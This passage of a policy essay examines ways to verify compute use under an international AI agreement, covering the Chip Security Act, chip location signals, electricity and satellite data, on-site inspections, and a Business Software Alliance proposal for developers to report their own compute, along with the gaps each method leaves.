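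The US Congress is considering a partial registry. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify where advanced chips are, through inspections, statements by companies or location signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia had privately told him it could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In mid-November, lawmakers were still deciding whether to attach the bill to the annual defense bill.

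To give a location signal, a chip would answer messages from servers around the world, and the response times would show roughly where it is. The chip signs its answers with a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart point out that an owner who extracts the key can fake the location.

The Chip Security Act would be of limited use to an AI agreement even if the signals worked perfectly. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March committee text, which applies to chips exported to or moved within foreign countries, so other governments could not use it to check data centers in the United States. The bill is also meant to detect smuggling, and a chip can be used to break an AI agreement without leaving its approved building.

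### Electricity data and inspections

Electricity data provide another check on the number of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100s, or one kilowatt per chip. If an operator declares 20,000 H100s but its site draws 35 megawatts month after month, the extra 15 megawatts could run about 15,000 more.

This check gets weaker as sites get bigger. At a one-gigawatt site, a 2% error in the expected power is 20 megawatts, enough for 20,000 H100s. The authority also has to know the type of chip, since newer chips perform more operations for the same electricity. A utility's records will be incomplete if the site generates some of its own power. The EU's energy database covers even quite small clusters, but operators report site by site, so it can't show how much any one customer used.

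Satellite images can reveal undeclared data centers, mainly by showing the cooling equipment that distinguishes them from other large buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten consider the method reliable above 10 megawatts and uncertain below that. A 10-megawatt site could still complete a training run of 10^26 operations within a year, and a developer could spread the chips over several smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity will become intractable as dangerous training requires less compute, well before chip tracking or monitoring of known sites fails.

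Inspectors can check some things on site that they can't check from remote data. They can count chips, compare serial numbers with a registry, and install cameras to confirm that the chips stay where they are. Scher and Thiergart note that inspections could start immediately because they require permission to enter but no new technology.

Getting permission to inspect has often been the hard part of verification. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts that Soviet objections to inspections delayed arms control during the Cold War, and that the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and intelligence instead. To protect trade secrets, the paper proposes inspecting only the largest clusters, perhaps by checking randomly chosen chips or racks for signs that someone has tampered with remote monitoring.

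An inspector can detect widespread tampering by checking a small random sample of racks. If an operator has tampered with 5% of the racks at a large site, an inspector who checks 60 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one that was tampered with. If the share is 1%, the chance falls to 45%. But a sample drawn from the operator's list will never include an undeclared rack, so inspectors also have to walk through the whole building.

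Audits should also come with little notice. The Chip Security Act allows "periodic" audits as one of several options, and Rehman objects that operators could move incriminating equipment before a scheduled visit. Rehman has no legal training, but this objection doesn't require it. The November 2025 draft treaty avoids the problem by requiring continuous on-site verification at declared clusters, which is far more intrusive than anything banks accept for tax reporting.

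### BSA's reversed model

BSA proposed in 2024 that a foreign customer with access to a very large amount of compute notify the US government itself. The provider would only check that the customer had done so, whereas a bank files reports on its customers. BSA also wanted an international framework in which developers report to their home governments and the governments share the information.

Having developers report their own compute use, with providers checking that they have filed, would avoid several of the failures of provider reporting. The provider would not have to work out what its customer was running, and it would give the government no customer records, so the Stored Communications Act should not prevent the arrangement. The developer can add up its use across four providers and its own data centers, which no provider can do. A French developer that rented chips in a haven would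 still have to report in France. The provider could also enforce the requirement to some extent by refusing to supply a customer that had filed nothing.

But the provider would confirm only that a notice exists, like a bank that asks for proof that a client has filed a tax return but doesn't report what is in the account. A developer could declare 1.1 × 10^26 operations, show its provider the receipt, and then use five times as much.

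If the duty began at 10^26 operations, as BSA suggested, the customer with four providers could avoid the duty entirely, because each provider would see 3 × 10^25 and none would ask for a notice. A company that runs its own data centers has no provider to ask it for one. The home government that receives the notice may not want to find a violation by one of its own leading companies.

A system of self-reporting depends heavily on the penalty for lying. The 2024 proposal included prison terms of up to 20 years and civil fines of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction. BSA opposed the prison terms and considered the fines more than sufficient. For a training run that costs $208 million, a fine of twice the value would be over $400 million. That might deter a company with assets in the country that imposes the fine, but it would do little to deter a state laboratory abroad.

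A change to BSA's model could restore much of the missing check. The provider would give each large customer a signed statement of the chip type, dates and chip-hours, and the customer would have to attach all its statements to its notice. Some taxpayers attach an employer's wage statement to their returns in much the same way. The provider would still not send the government any information about named customers.

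To expose missing statements, the provider would report the total chip-hours used by all its large customers. If that total was 300 million and the customers' statements added up to 279 million, 21 million hours would be missing from the statements, as much as the customer in the example got from one of its four providers. The governments that received the notices would have to pool the statements to find the gap. If a provider had only one or two large customers, its total would effectively identify them, and the provider might again need a legal exception to report it.
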